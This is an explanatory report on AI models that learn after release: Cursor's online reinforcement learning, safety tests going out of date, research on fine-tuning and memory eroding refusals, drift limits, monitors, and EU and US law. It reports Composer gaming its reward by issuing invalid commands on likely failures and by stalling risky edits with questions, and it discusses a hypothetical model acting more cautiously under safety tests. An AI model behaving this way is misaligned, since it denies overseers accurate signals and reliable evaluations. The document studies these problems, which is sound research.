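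The test used Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights, and questions about Wikipedia passages. The unmodified model answered 32.7% correctly without seeing the passage. Training on the passage raised this only to 33.5%, and adding statements the model had written without practice raised it to 39.7%. Using statements it wrote after practice instead raised it to 47.0%, slightly higher than with statements from the much larger GPT-4.1. However, when the model was trained on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages declined.

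A model can also train on practice problems that it writes itself. Tandon and colleagues describe how AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, did this for each test problem. It generated easier related problems and trained on them by reinforcement learning before it tried the original.

One way to limit forgetting is to change fewer weights. Lin and colleagues used a network with a large table of memory slots, where each token activates only a few slots. For each new fact, they updated only the slots that the fact activated much more strongly than ordinary text does. The model learned the new facts about as well as with the other methods, and its score on the older questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA. The result is promising, but it comes from a small model with a special architecture. Short facts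 are also easier to store in separate places than a skill that draws on the whole network.

### Updates pooled from many users

Pooling merges what a system has learned from many users into one model that serves them all. Cursor has published the most detailed accounts of doing this with a commercial product. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

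0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To learn this, it uses a policy gradient:

gradient of the average reward = average of R × ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. An accepted suggestion moves the weights so that similar suggestions become more likely, and a rejected one does the opposite.

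The formula holds only for actions that the current model has taken. After each update, Cursor must therefore release the new version to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in September 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, if they worked at the same pace. Most of the improvement therefore came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

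Composer, the larger model that carries out whole programming tasks, learns through the five-hour cycle described earlier, in which Cursor serves the model, collects feedback, computes an update, tests it and releases it. The new versions go to users who have chosen Cursor's Auto setting. Feedback on an edit usually arrives within an hour, but single reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of them. The tests before release include tasks from Cursor engineers' own work.

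Besides the 2% to 3% gains in users' reactions, Jackson and colleagues report that response times fell by 10.3%. They give no sample sizes or margins of error. They also give no figure for forgetting, although the tests before release should catch the worst cases of it. The gains are modest next to those from training before release. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model from the Chinese company Moonshot that Cursor built it on. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), that improvement came from further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

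Composer also learned ways to avoid penalties from live use. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, and the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed this by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

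RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the loop for code completion, which other companies can copy. The system trains the model on accepted and rejected suggestions, then releases the new model if it beats the old one in a comparison with users.

### How much of reinforcement learning is inference?

Reinforcement learning scores groups of attempts at a task, and generating each attempt, or rollout, is ordinary inference. By the earlier estimates, generating a token takes 2P operations and learning from it takes 6P. If the system learns from each rollout once, inference accounts for a quarter of the operations.

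Inference usually takes a much larger share of the hardware's time, for two reasons. First, many rollouts teach the model nothing, because when all the attempts in a group earn the same score, none is better than average and the gradient is zero. If half the groups end this way and the system skips training on them, inference rises to 40% of the operations. Second, generation uses chips inefficiently, because the model writes one token at a time, whereas training processes whole texts at once. If, for illustration, generation runs at 10% of a chip's peak speed and training at 40%, inference then takes 73% of the chip time. Cursor gives no such breakdown for Composer 2, but it says that the backward pass is not a bottleneck, so it can use slower, more precise arithmetic there.

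Training and inference can take place far apart. Cursor ran inference for Composer 2 through another company, Fireworks AI, on clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to shared storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them. Although the model has about a trillion weights and all of them could change, each set of changes compressed to a few gigabytes. The inference clusters could switch to the new weights in the middle of a rollout.

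A company that learns from live use does not need separate rollouts, because users' sessions serve that purpose. A data centre that only answers customers' requests can then supply most of the raw material for training elsewhere, and its work looks the same whether or not anyone trains on the results. The potential scale is large. The Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading laboratory's compute goes to inference, and criticises this use of compute for not improving the model.

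### What companies had released by late 2026

Cursor has released specialised programming models that learn from pooled live use. Tab was its default completion model by September 2025, and Composer 1.5 received updates through the five-hour loop in early 2026. Composer 2 followed in March 2026, and then Composer 2.5, which is also based on Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Adapters for individual customers, such as those on Vertex AI, are also an established product, but the customer normally starts each training run, so the adapter does not learn continuously from use.

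The leading general-purpose assistants appear to have kept their weights fixed between releases. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, December 2025) stated that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. In mid-2026, the Dwarkesh Podcast still treated the lack of such updates as a missed opportunity. The memory and skill features that *Continual Learning Exam* described in Codex and Claude Cowork in October 2026 do not change the weights.

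Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. Google has presented Titans and a follow-up called Nested Learning as research, and Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. None of these predictions or projects is evidence of a general-purpose product whose weights are updated from daily use.

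Outsiders would find it hard to tell if this changed. A developer could collect users' sessions for three months, train on them and release the result as an ordinary new model. This would be pooled learning with a longer interval than Cursor's, but the product and the inference behind it would look the same.

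## Do safety tests still hold after a system has learned in use?

Companies and governments test AI models before release and rely on the results for months afterward. This works only while the model stays the same, so learning in use creates a safety problem even where no rule limits compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from a research group in Oxford, sets out the problem in roughly these steps:

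1. An evaluator, such as a government's AI safety institute, receives a model M from its developer.
2. The evaluator tests M and reports on its abilities and risks.
3. The developer releases the model. If the weights stay fixed, users meet the same M, and the report remains valid until the next version.
4. If the model learns from its users, they meet M′, then M″ and so on, while the report still describes M.

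The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which updates its weights as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and can give only limited help with exploiting security flaws. Over the next six months, security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them, which the essay calls capability drift. Other users, many with an honest purpose, object when CodeBot refuses a request. Because CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it refuses less and less. The essay calls this refusal erosion. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal style of a safety test and behave more cautiously during one.

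The argument shows that the report describes an older model, but not that the report is wrong. Whether it is wrong depends on how much the model's behaviour has changed in the areas the evaluator tested, and the essay offers scenarios rather than measurements of that change. The essay also assumes that a learning model has no distinct versions, but Cursor's model does, and the company runs its own tests on each one before release. Outside evaluation is harder. In the essay's example, experts press a model for help with biological weapons, and no outside body could repeat that every five hours.

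### Harmless training can weaken refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers given the worst score.

| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
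|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

After one pass of fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave about 105 fully harmful answers, up from 18. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. Mixing 250 to 1,000 safety examples into the training data lowered the share of fully harmful answers to between 20% and 22%, still about four times the original rate.

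Those models are now old, but later experiments found similar effects. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a replication on the Mistral-7B family. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful material did. The largest effect was in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), where the success rate of attempts to get around the safety training of three speech-input models rose from single digits to as much as 87%. The worst results came from training on harmless recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful ones, so training on a random sample of users' speech would probably weaken safety less.

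The audio models still detected harmful requests after training but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the mechanism that produces refusals, and that this explains why safety is easy to damage but possible to recover. In later work, Qi and colleagues proposed another explanation, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, so little else prevents a harmful answer once the model no longer opens with a refusal.

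In all these cases, researchers chose the training data, whereas CodeBot would learn from whatever its users did. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this by testing models after they had trained on coding problems the models had written themselves. Every model became less safe. In a run of 200 training steps, with a test every 10, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterward raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) addresses refusal erosion more directly. It trains a model to answer harmless requests that it had wrongly refused, and examines when the model starts to comply with harmful ones too.

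### Memory can change safety behaviour by itself

Users deal with the whole system, including the notes it stores, and several experiments have found that notes alone can make a safety test out of date. The Oxford essay leaves memory out of its argument, treating a model that looks up stored text as unchanged because its weights haven't changed.

Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of practice on ordinary software problems. The agent summarised its strategies as text. Before practice, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful results rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the strategies as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

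Memory can also change a system's behavior suddenly. In a simulation by the same group, a customer service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. The test used only ten queries at a time, but it suggests that an operator who tests at fixed intervals might not notice such a change until the next test.

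In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents collect experience from harmless tasks only, then gave them harmful web tasks. The agents received either that experience or, as a control, extra instructions of the same length, because a longer prompt can itself affect a model. The figures are the percentage of harmful tasks the agents carried out.

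| Model | Before | With experience | With extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the memories describing how to complete tasks but never when to decline them. In some cases, the memory had just fixed formatting errors that previously stopped the agent from finishing. These made up at most 17% of the newly unsafe cases on the web tasks, but 18% to 39% in a household simulation. Safety did not recover as the agents gained more experience. Adding memories of refusals helped, but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

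Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how the risk grows with the amount stored. They found that counting violations over time can mislead. On a mailbox from the energy company Enron, violations rose even for an agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The researchers therefore saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 questions to each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model without memory answered safely. In simulated medical and university offices, violation rates reached 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, and often stayed at 10% to 20% for one that favoured recent records. A typical failure was using one patient's details in a reply to another. The questions came from a set that had already caused failures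 in a pilot, so the rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

They also tested newer models on 20 programming tasks that involved passwords or other credentials. With up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes, agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all exposed credentials more often. Opus changed least. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% (two tasks) on one platform and 30% (six tasks) on another.

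*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) compared personal assistants that could edit their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. The self-editing assistants completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. That contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged copy passed and the changed one failed. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the self-editing assistants failed 32% and the unchanged copies failed 24%. This smaller gap is a better guide to the size of the effect, although the researchers were looking for failures there too.

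Memory can also affect actions that look routine. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that a stored preference, such as saving money, shifted the settings agents chose when the preference did not apply. This happened in 38% to 83% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

Another concern in the essay is that a model might learn from repeated tests how to pass them. These experiments avoid that by testing a saved copy and writing nothing back to its memory. An operator could do the same with weights. An outside evaluator would need access to the copy.

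### Can an operator undo what a system has learned?

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an operator can delete a harmful document from memory, while removing a harmful pattern from weights would be like brain surgery. That comparison is about removing a single memory or lesson. An operator willing to lose everything learned since a certain date can reverse either kind of change exactly, by emptying the memory or by restoring an earlier copy of the weights (a checkpoint).

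Checkpoints are affordable to store. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, so 800 full versions, or six months of updates at Cursor's fastest pace, would need about 112 terabytes. Choosing which version to restore is harder. If safety declined gradually, as in the self-training experiment, no single version marks where the decline began, and going further back discards more useful learning. Restoring an old version also does not undo the emails the system sent or the refunds it paid in the meantime.

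An old version may also be unsuitable for current conditions. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) tested this with agents that edit their own programs while users withdraw permissions and change what the agents may do. The rollback procedure searched for an earlier program that passed the current checks, and paused the agent if it found none. In the main experiment, the programs were fully correct at the end, and average running costs fell by more than 43%, excluding the checks. However, the checks covered rules that a computer could verify, such as whether the agent had permission, and it is harder to check whether an agent refuses harmful requests.

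Selective deletion from memory is also more complicated than the essay suggests, because memory systems write new memories from old ones. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a system derived 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Deleting a user's message did not delete the summaries or paraphrases based on it. One version of Mem0, a popular memory system, also copied the text of deleted memories into a history table. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers deleted the original records but kept summaries of the key facts. They could still extract some of the deleted information word for word, with leakage scores of 0.20 for Gemma and 0.22 for GPT-4o-mini in the worst-affected part of memory. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, Ohrimenko (2026) found that current models failed to delete information even when they claimed to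 have forgotten it.

Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages each message drew on, so that a deletion can extend to later messages that used the deleted one. In her experiments, this removed most of the targeted information while keeping the assistant useful. No comparable record exists for weights, because each update blends many examples into the same numbers. The essay is therefore right that memory is easier to correct selectively than weights, but only if the operator recorded where each memory came from. There is little evidence that such repairs last. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 683 papers and found few that repaired derived memories or tested whether the problem returned once learning resumed.

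### Drift limits

The essay proposes keeping a deployed model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and retesting it if it moves further. *RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for two consecutive versions:

D = the probability that the two versions respond to a request with different outcomes,

where the outcomes are broad types such as answering, refusing or referring the request to a person. An operator estimates D on a fixed set of test requests.

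Suppose the set has 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the tested version refuses all 100. If an update makes the model answer every harmful request and changes nothing else, D is 1%. If another update makes it answer 300 harmless questions that it used to refer to a person, D is 3%. A 2% limit would block the harmless update and allow the dangerous one, so operators need separate limits for the behaviours that matter most. D also misses changes in the content of answers, because an accurate answer and a dangerous one both count as answers.

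*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a test in which the developer declares in advance which behaviour an update should change, and the test measures how often the old and new versions disagree on everything else. This suits learning systems better than a limit on all behavioural change, which would reject any update that did what it was meant to do. If each update changes at most 0.1% of the behaviour outside its scope, n updates change at most n × 0.1%. For 800 updates the bound is 80%, which is almost no protection. An operator who updates often must therefore compare each new version with both the previous one and the one that evaluators originally tested.

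Small changes are also hard to distinguish from chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the example of a model whose rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 questions per version, that is 4 misaligned answers versus 9, which could easily be chance. With 10,000, it is 40 versus 90, which almost certainly is not. The paper recommends first comparing two samples from the same model to see how much apparent drift is only noise.

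*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking an agent's current memory against a trusted record by converting both into vectors and measuring the distance between them. But two notes can have nearly the same wording and opposite meanings, so a small distance does not prove that the memory is still correct.

Researchers have so far tested automatic responses to drift mostly outside language models. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a system that switches to a safe fallback when its risk estimate exceeds a limit, and tests it on streams of data such as medical images.

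Another hope in the essay is that researchers will learn to check the internal mechanisms behind refusals after each batch of updates, which might give earlier warning than behavioural tests. According to the essay, the tools for this do not exist yet. The audio experiment suggests one difficulty, because a check on whether the model still recognised harmful requests would have found nothing wrong, even though the model had stopped refusing them.

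### Update logs

A log of what a system learned, and when, helps an operator find the cause of a change. Shao and colleagues used logs to trace the service agent's collapse to a single refund. Some memory systems already keep this kind of history. Kumiho, described in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), permanently stores every revision of a memory and marks which one is active.

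Logs are less helpful for predicting how weight updates will change a system's behaviour. An inspector who read every example in the Alpaca dataset would have found nothing harmful, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly six times as many harmful answers after training on it. A log of training data is still useful if the operator also keeps the checkpoints, because testers can then find the batch after which behaviour changed.

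Complete logs also conflict with deletion, because a permanent history of every memory keeps text that a user may have asked the operator to erase, as Mem0's history table did.

### Separating stable from changeable parts

The essay's other technical proposal is to keep safety behaviour in components that do not learn. It points out that ordinary networks have no division between the weights responsible for safety and the rest. Researchers have tried to create such a division during training. RefusalGuard protects the internal structure that produces refusals. In training on the mathematics problems, it preserved safety much better than ordinary adapter training and remained competitive on the mathematics. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety as the first task a model learned and tries to preserve it with methods for reducing forgetting.

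Freezing the original weights is not enough to preserve safety. The ordinary training in the RefusalGuard experiment changed only LoRA adapters, and safety still declined. The memory experiments kept all the weights fixed. A frozen component can still behave differently when the parts around it change. Das and colleagues saw this when assistants wrote themselves rules for "all future" tasks. These rules often took priority over the safety instructions at the top of the same file.

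An operator can also put a fixed monitor outside the system that learns. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that inspects the retrieved memories before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of violations in the office simulations, but judging from their accuracy figures, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Das and colleagues monitored the assistant's written reasoning instead. Their monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the fault lay inside a tool that the assistant had written, because the reasoning then looked harmless. One such tool removed private details only on request instead of by default.

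Both monitors read text, which keeps its meaning when the model changes. A monitor that reads the model's internal numbers is more fragile, because an update can change what those numbers represent. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated such shifts and found that safety classifiers trained on an earlier version of a model can fail badly. An operator who relies on such a monitor would have to retest both it and the model after each update.

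## How do existing laws treat models that change after release?

AI laws usually place duties on a particular system or model, so they need a way to decide when a changed version counts as a new one. Lawmakers have mostly asked whether someone assessed the change in advance, or how much compute went into it. These tests can give very different results for a model that its operator updates every day.

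### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of certain medical devices. Before release, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment. This shows that the system meets requirements on accuracy, human oversight, data quality and other matters. Article 3(23), in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a substantial modification as a change after release that

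- the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and
- either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes in advance.

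A high-risk system that learns every day therefore needs an initial assessment broad enough to cover its updates. Otherwise the provider might have to repeat the assessment daily, which would be impractical even though EU product guidance lets it skip tests on aspects that haven't changed. The provider cannot describe in advance exactly what the system will learn, but it can specify the kind of data, the training method, the tests and the range within which performance must stay.

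CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) interprets the exception to mean, roughly, that changes from online learning can fall outside the definition if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Its interpretation seems right, because the exception would cover almost nothing if providers had to describe every change exactly. This reading also gives providers a reason to set wide limits. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

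One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that retrains a hiring tool on the last twelve months of applications. The purpose and the kind of data stay the same, but the tool's accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The retailer might also lower the score needed for the shortlist, which could change the risks without any training. In both cases, how the law treats the change depends on what the initial assessment covered.

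The definition refers to changes in a system, so it covers more than changes in weights. CERRE lists new tools, additional data sources and revised system prompts among the changes that could affect compliance. An assistant that became less safe because of its notes, like the agents in the memory experiments, could therefore fall under the same rule as one whose weights had changed.

Article 15(4) applies even to changes the provider planned. It requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, feedback loops in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. If the hiring tool favours graduates of one university, the retailer interviews and hires mostly those graduates, and the next round of training data makes the preference look justified. Frequent updates would strengthen the loop sooner.

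Assessing each system separately can also miss problems that an update to one system causes in another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetics, and a third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The first system's provider updates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarm system was designed around the old scores and may now work less well, even though it hasn't changed. If the first system changed every day, the inputs to the other two would also change every day.

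None of these high-risk rules applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified by their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

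### Planned changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though it generally needs one for any change outside the plan.

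An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software guides medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists as they take images of the heart. In its January 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's predetermined plan for future modifications. Congress explicitly provided for such plans in law in 2022.

A plan for this kind of software might, for example, allow retraining on images from new ultrasound probes if the new version does at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of test patients. FDA guidance also allows for automatic updates, so daily updates are possible in principle. However, the FDA recommends that plans be limited to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. That is realistic for a device that performs one measurable task, but a general-purpose assistant has thousands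 of uses, and its provider could not list in advance everything it might learn from them.

### The European compute threshold

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which rely on compute. If a model's training takes more than 10²⁵ operations in total, the Act presumes that it has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

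The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's large pre-training run and everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, as part of the same model. A daily update therefore does not create a new model, but its compute adds to the model's total. A provider whose model is below the compute threshold must keep monitoring that total for as long as the model exists. Above the threshold, the provider must assess risks continuously, and may combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at intervals and before important decisions.

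A provider could challenge this interpretation by arguing that later updates do not count, because Recital 111 of the Act describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment". The Commission's view seems stronger, because the article that sets the threshold contains no such limit. Under the other reading, a developer could release a model early and do much of its training afterward without that compute being counted. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

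The Commission counts all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including some that changes no weights. If a provider generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes compute used for tests, failed experiments and training separate reward models. It also excludes compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A provider could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it generates.

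Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned six months before the guidelines that the word "cumulative" would have to be read broadly to cover newer sources of ability, such as longer reasoning. The Commission has since interpreted it to include the generation of training data, but not the inference used to answer users' questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times more inference on a task can improve results as much as three to ten times more pre-training. With that much more inference, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with at least 2.7 × 10²⁵, while its official total stayed the same. Improvement through notes and memory does not add to the total either.

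The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Every later version legally counts as the same model, so a model released in June 2025 keeps this extra time even if its provider has updated it hundreds of times.

### How many daily updates does it take to pass the threshold?

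Take the 70-billion-weight model from earlier and suppose that its training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations. By the formula 6 × P × D, this corresponds to about 21.4 trillion tokens. The model is 10²⁴ operations short of the threshold. If it learns from 10 billion tokens every day, each update takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²¹ operations,

and 10²⁴ / (4.2 × 10²¹) is about 238.1. The model therefore passes 10²⁵ on its 239th update, after nearly eight months.

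The answer changes if the provider also has to count the inference that produced the training data, at 2 × P operations per token.

| What the provider counts each day | Operations per day | Update that passes 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 239th |
| Learning, plus generating the same 10 billion tokens | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 179th |
| Learning, plus generating 100 billion tokens and keeping the best tenth | 1.82 × 10²² | 55th |
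| Learning, plus processing 1 trillion tokens in users' sessions | 1.44 × 10²³ | 7th |

The guidelines clearly support the second and third rows if the provider generates private data for training. The last row is uncertain. It represents a company like Cursor, whose training data comes from serving customers. A literal reading of the guidelines could include this inference, because the model's private outputs become training data, and even discarded outputs count. But Recital 111 refers to work intended to improve the model, and the company would have answered its customers anyway. The two readings differ by more than seven months for the same model with the same updates.

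The European Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%. If the reported total is 9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so the model might already be over the threshold. The margin in each direction equals the compute used by about 643 daily updates.

Passing the threshold is also a poor measure of how dangerous the model has become. By the 239th update, it has learned from about 11% more tokens than it had at release. The extra training might have made it much better at finding security flaws or only slightly better at formatting spreadsheets. A provider that updates on a fixed schedule could calculate in advance when the model will pass the threshold. The duty to notify begins once the provider knows this will happen, so the provider might have to tell the Commission months before the 239th update.

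### When another company makes the updates

Companies often train models that someone else developed, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. According to the European Commission, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

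For the example model, one third is 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company making the same daily updates would exceed this with its 715th update, after almost two years. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to weight changes, so using inference to generate training data would not bring that date forward. Once the company becomes the provider, its documentation duties cover only the modification. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the company also takes on the heavier duties for such models.

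A company that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, has to use a substitute threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which the daily updates would exceed on day 8 instead of day 715. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ operations, which they would exceed on day 794.

The two thresholds also leave a 16-month gap. After its 239th update, the example model has been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but the company updating it does not become its provider under the one-third test until the 715th. The original developer has not done the extra training, so apparently neither would have to notify the Commission during the gap, unless the updates had changed the model significantly in some other way. The Commission calls the one-third test indicative and says few modifications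 currently meet it, so it may well revise the figure.

With adapters, it may be unclear who is modifying the model. A customer might supply the data and start the training while the provider keeps the weights on its own servers. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in such cases, which suggests the provider could be responsible. The guidelines don't specify whether a provider with 10,000 customers should then add up the compute used to train all their adapters. Doing so would make little sense if the adapters stay separate, since training one does not improve the others. If the provider pooled them into a shared model, all of that compute would contribute to it.

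### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It expressly counts compute from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after release. This wording avoids the dispute over Recital 111. Ord notes that the law also uses a revenue threshold to decide which companies it covers, and its most demanding duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The example model would be far below the compute threshold and, at 4.2 × 10²¹ operations a day, would need about 59 years of updates to reach it.

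For models already above the threshold, it is unclear which updates require a new report. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law sets no figure for "substantially". A developer could treat each daily update as minor, even if a year of updates made the model very different from the one it last reported. As with drift limits, the remedy is to compare each version with the last one reported.

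New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's approach, and it also applies to large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Incident-reporting duties suit models that are updated daily because they apply whichever version caused the incident, but they only help after something has gone wrong.

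### An export rule that separated training from inference

In January 2025, the US government issued a rule that treated training and inference differently. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, which administers American export controls, and set conditions for companies that wanted approval to run large numbers of advanced chips abroad. In the text published by BIS, the conditions for the most advanced models (broadly, closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) were as follows:

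- Companies needed permission to train such a model outside the United States and a list of close allies, or to rent out computers for a customer based elsewhere to train one.
- They could fine-tune such a model if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations.
- They could sell access to models, or rent out computers, for inference. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States.

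The rule therefore allowed a good deal of learning during use. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations could receive another 2.5 × 10²⁵ abroad, more than many earlier models used in all their training. If each daily update used about 0.047% of the original compute, as in the worked example, the operator could make 535 updates before exceeding the limit.

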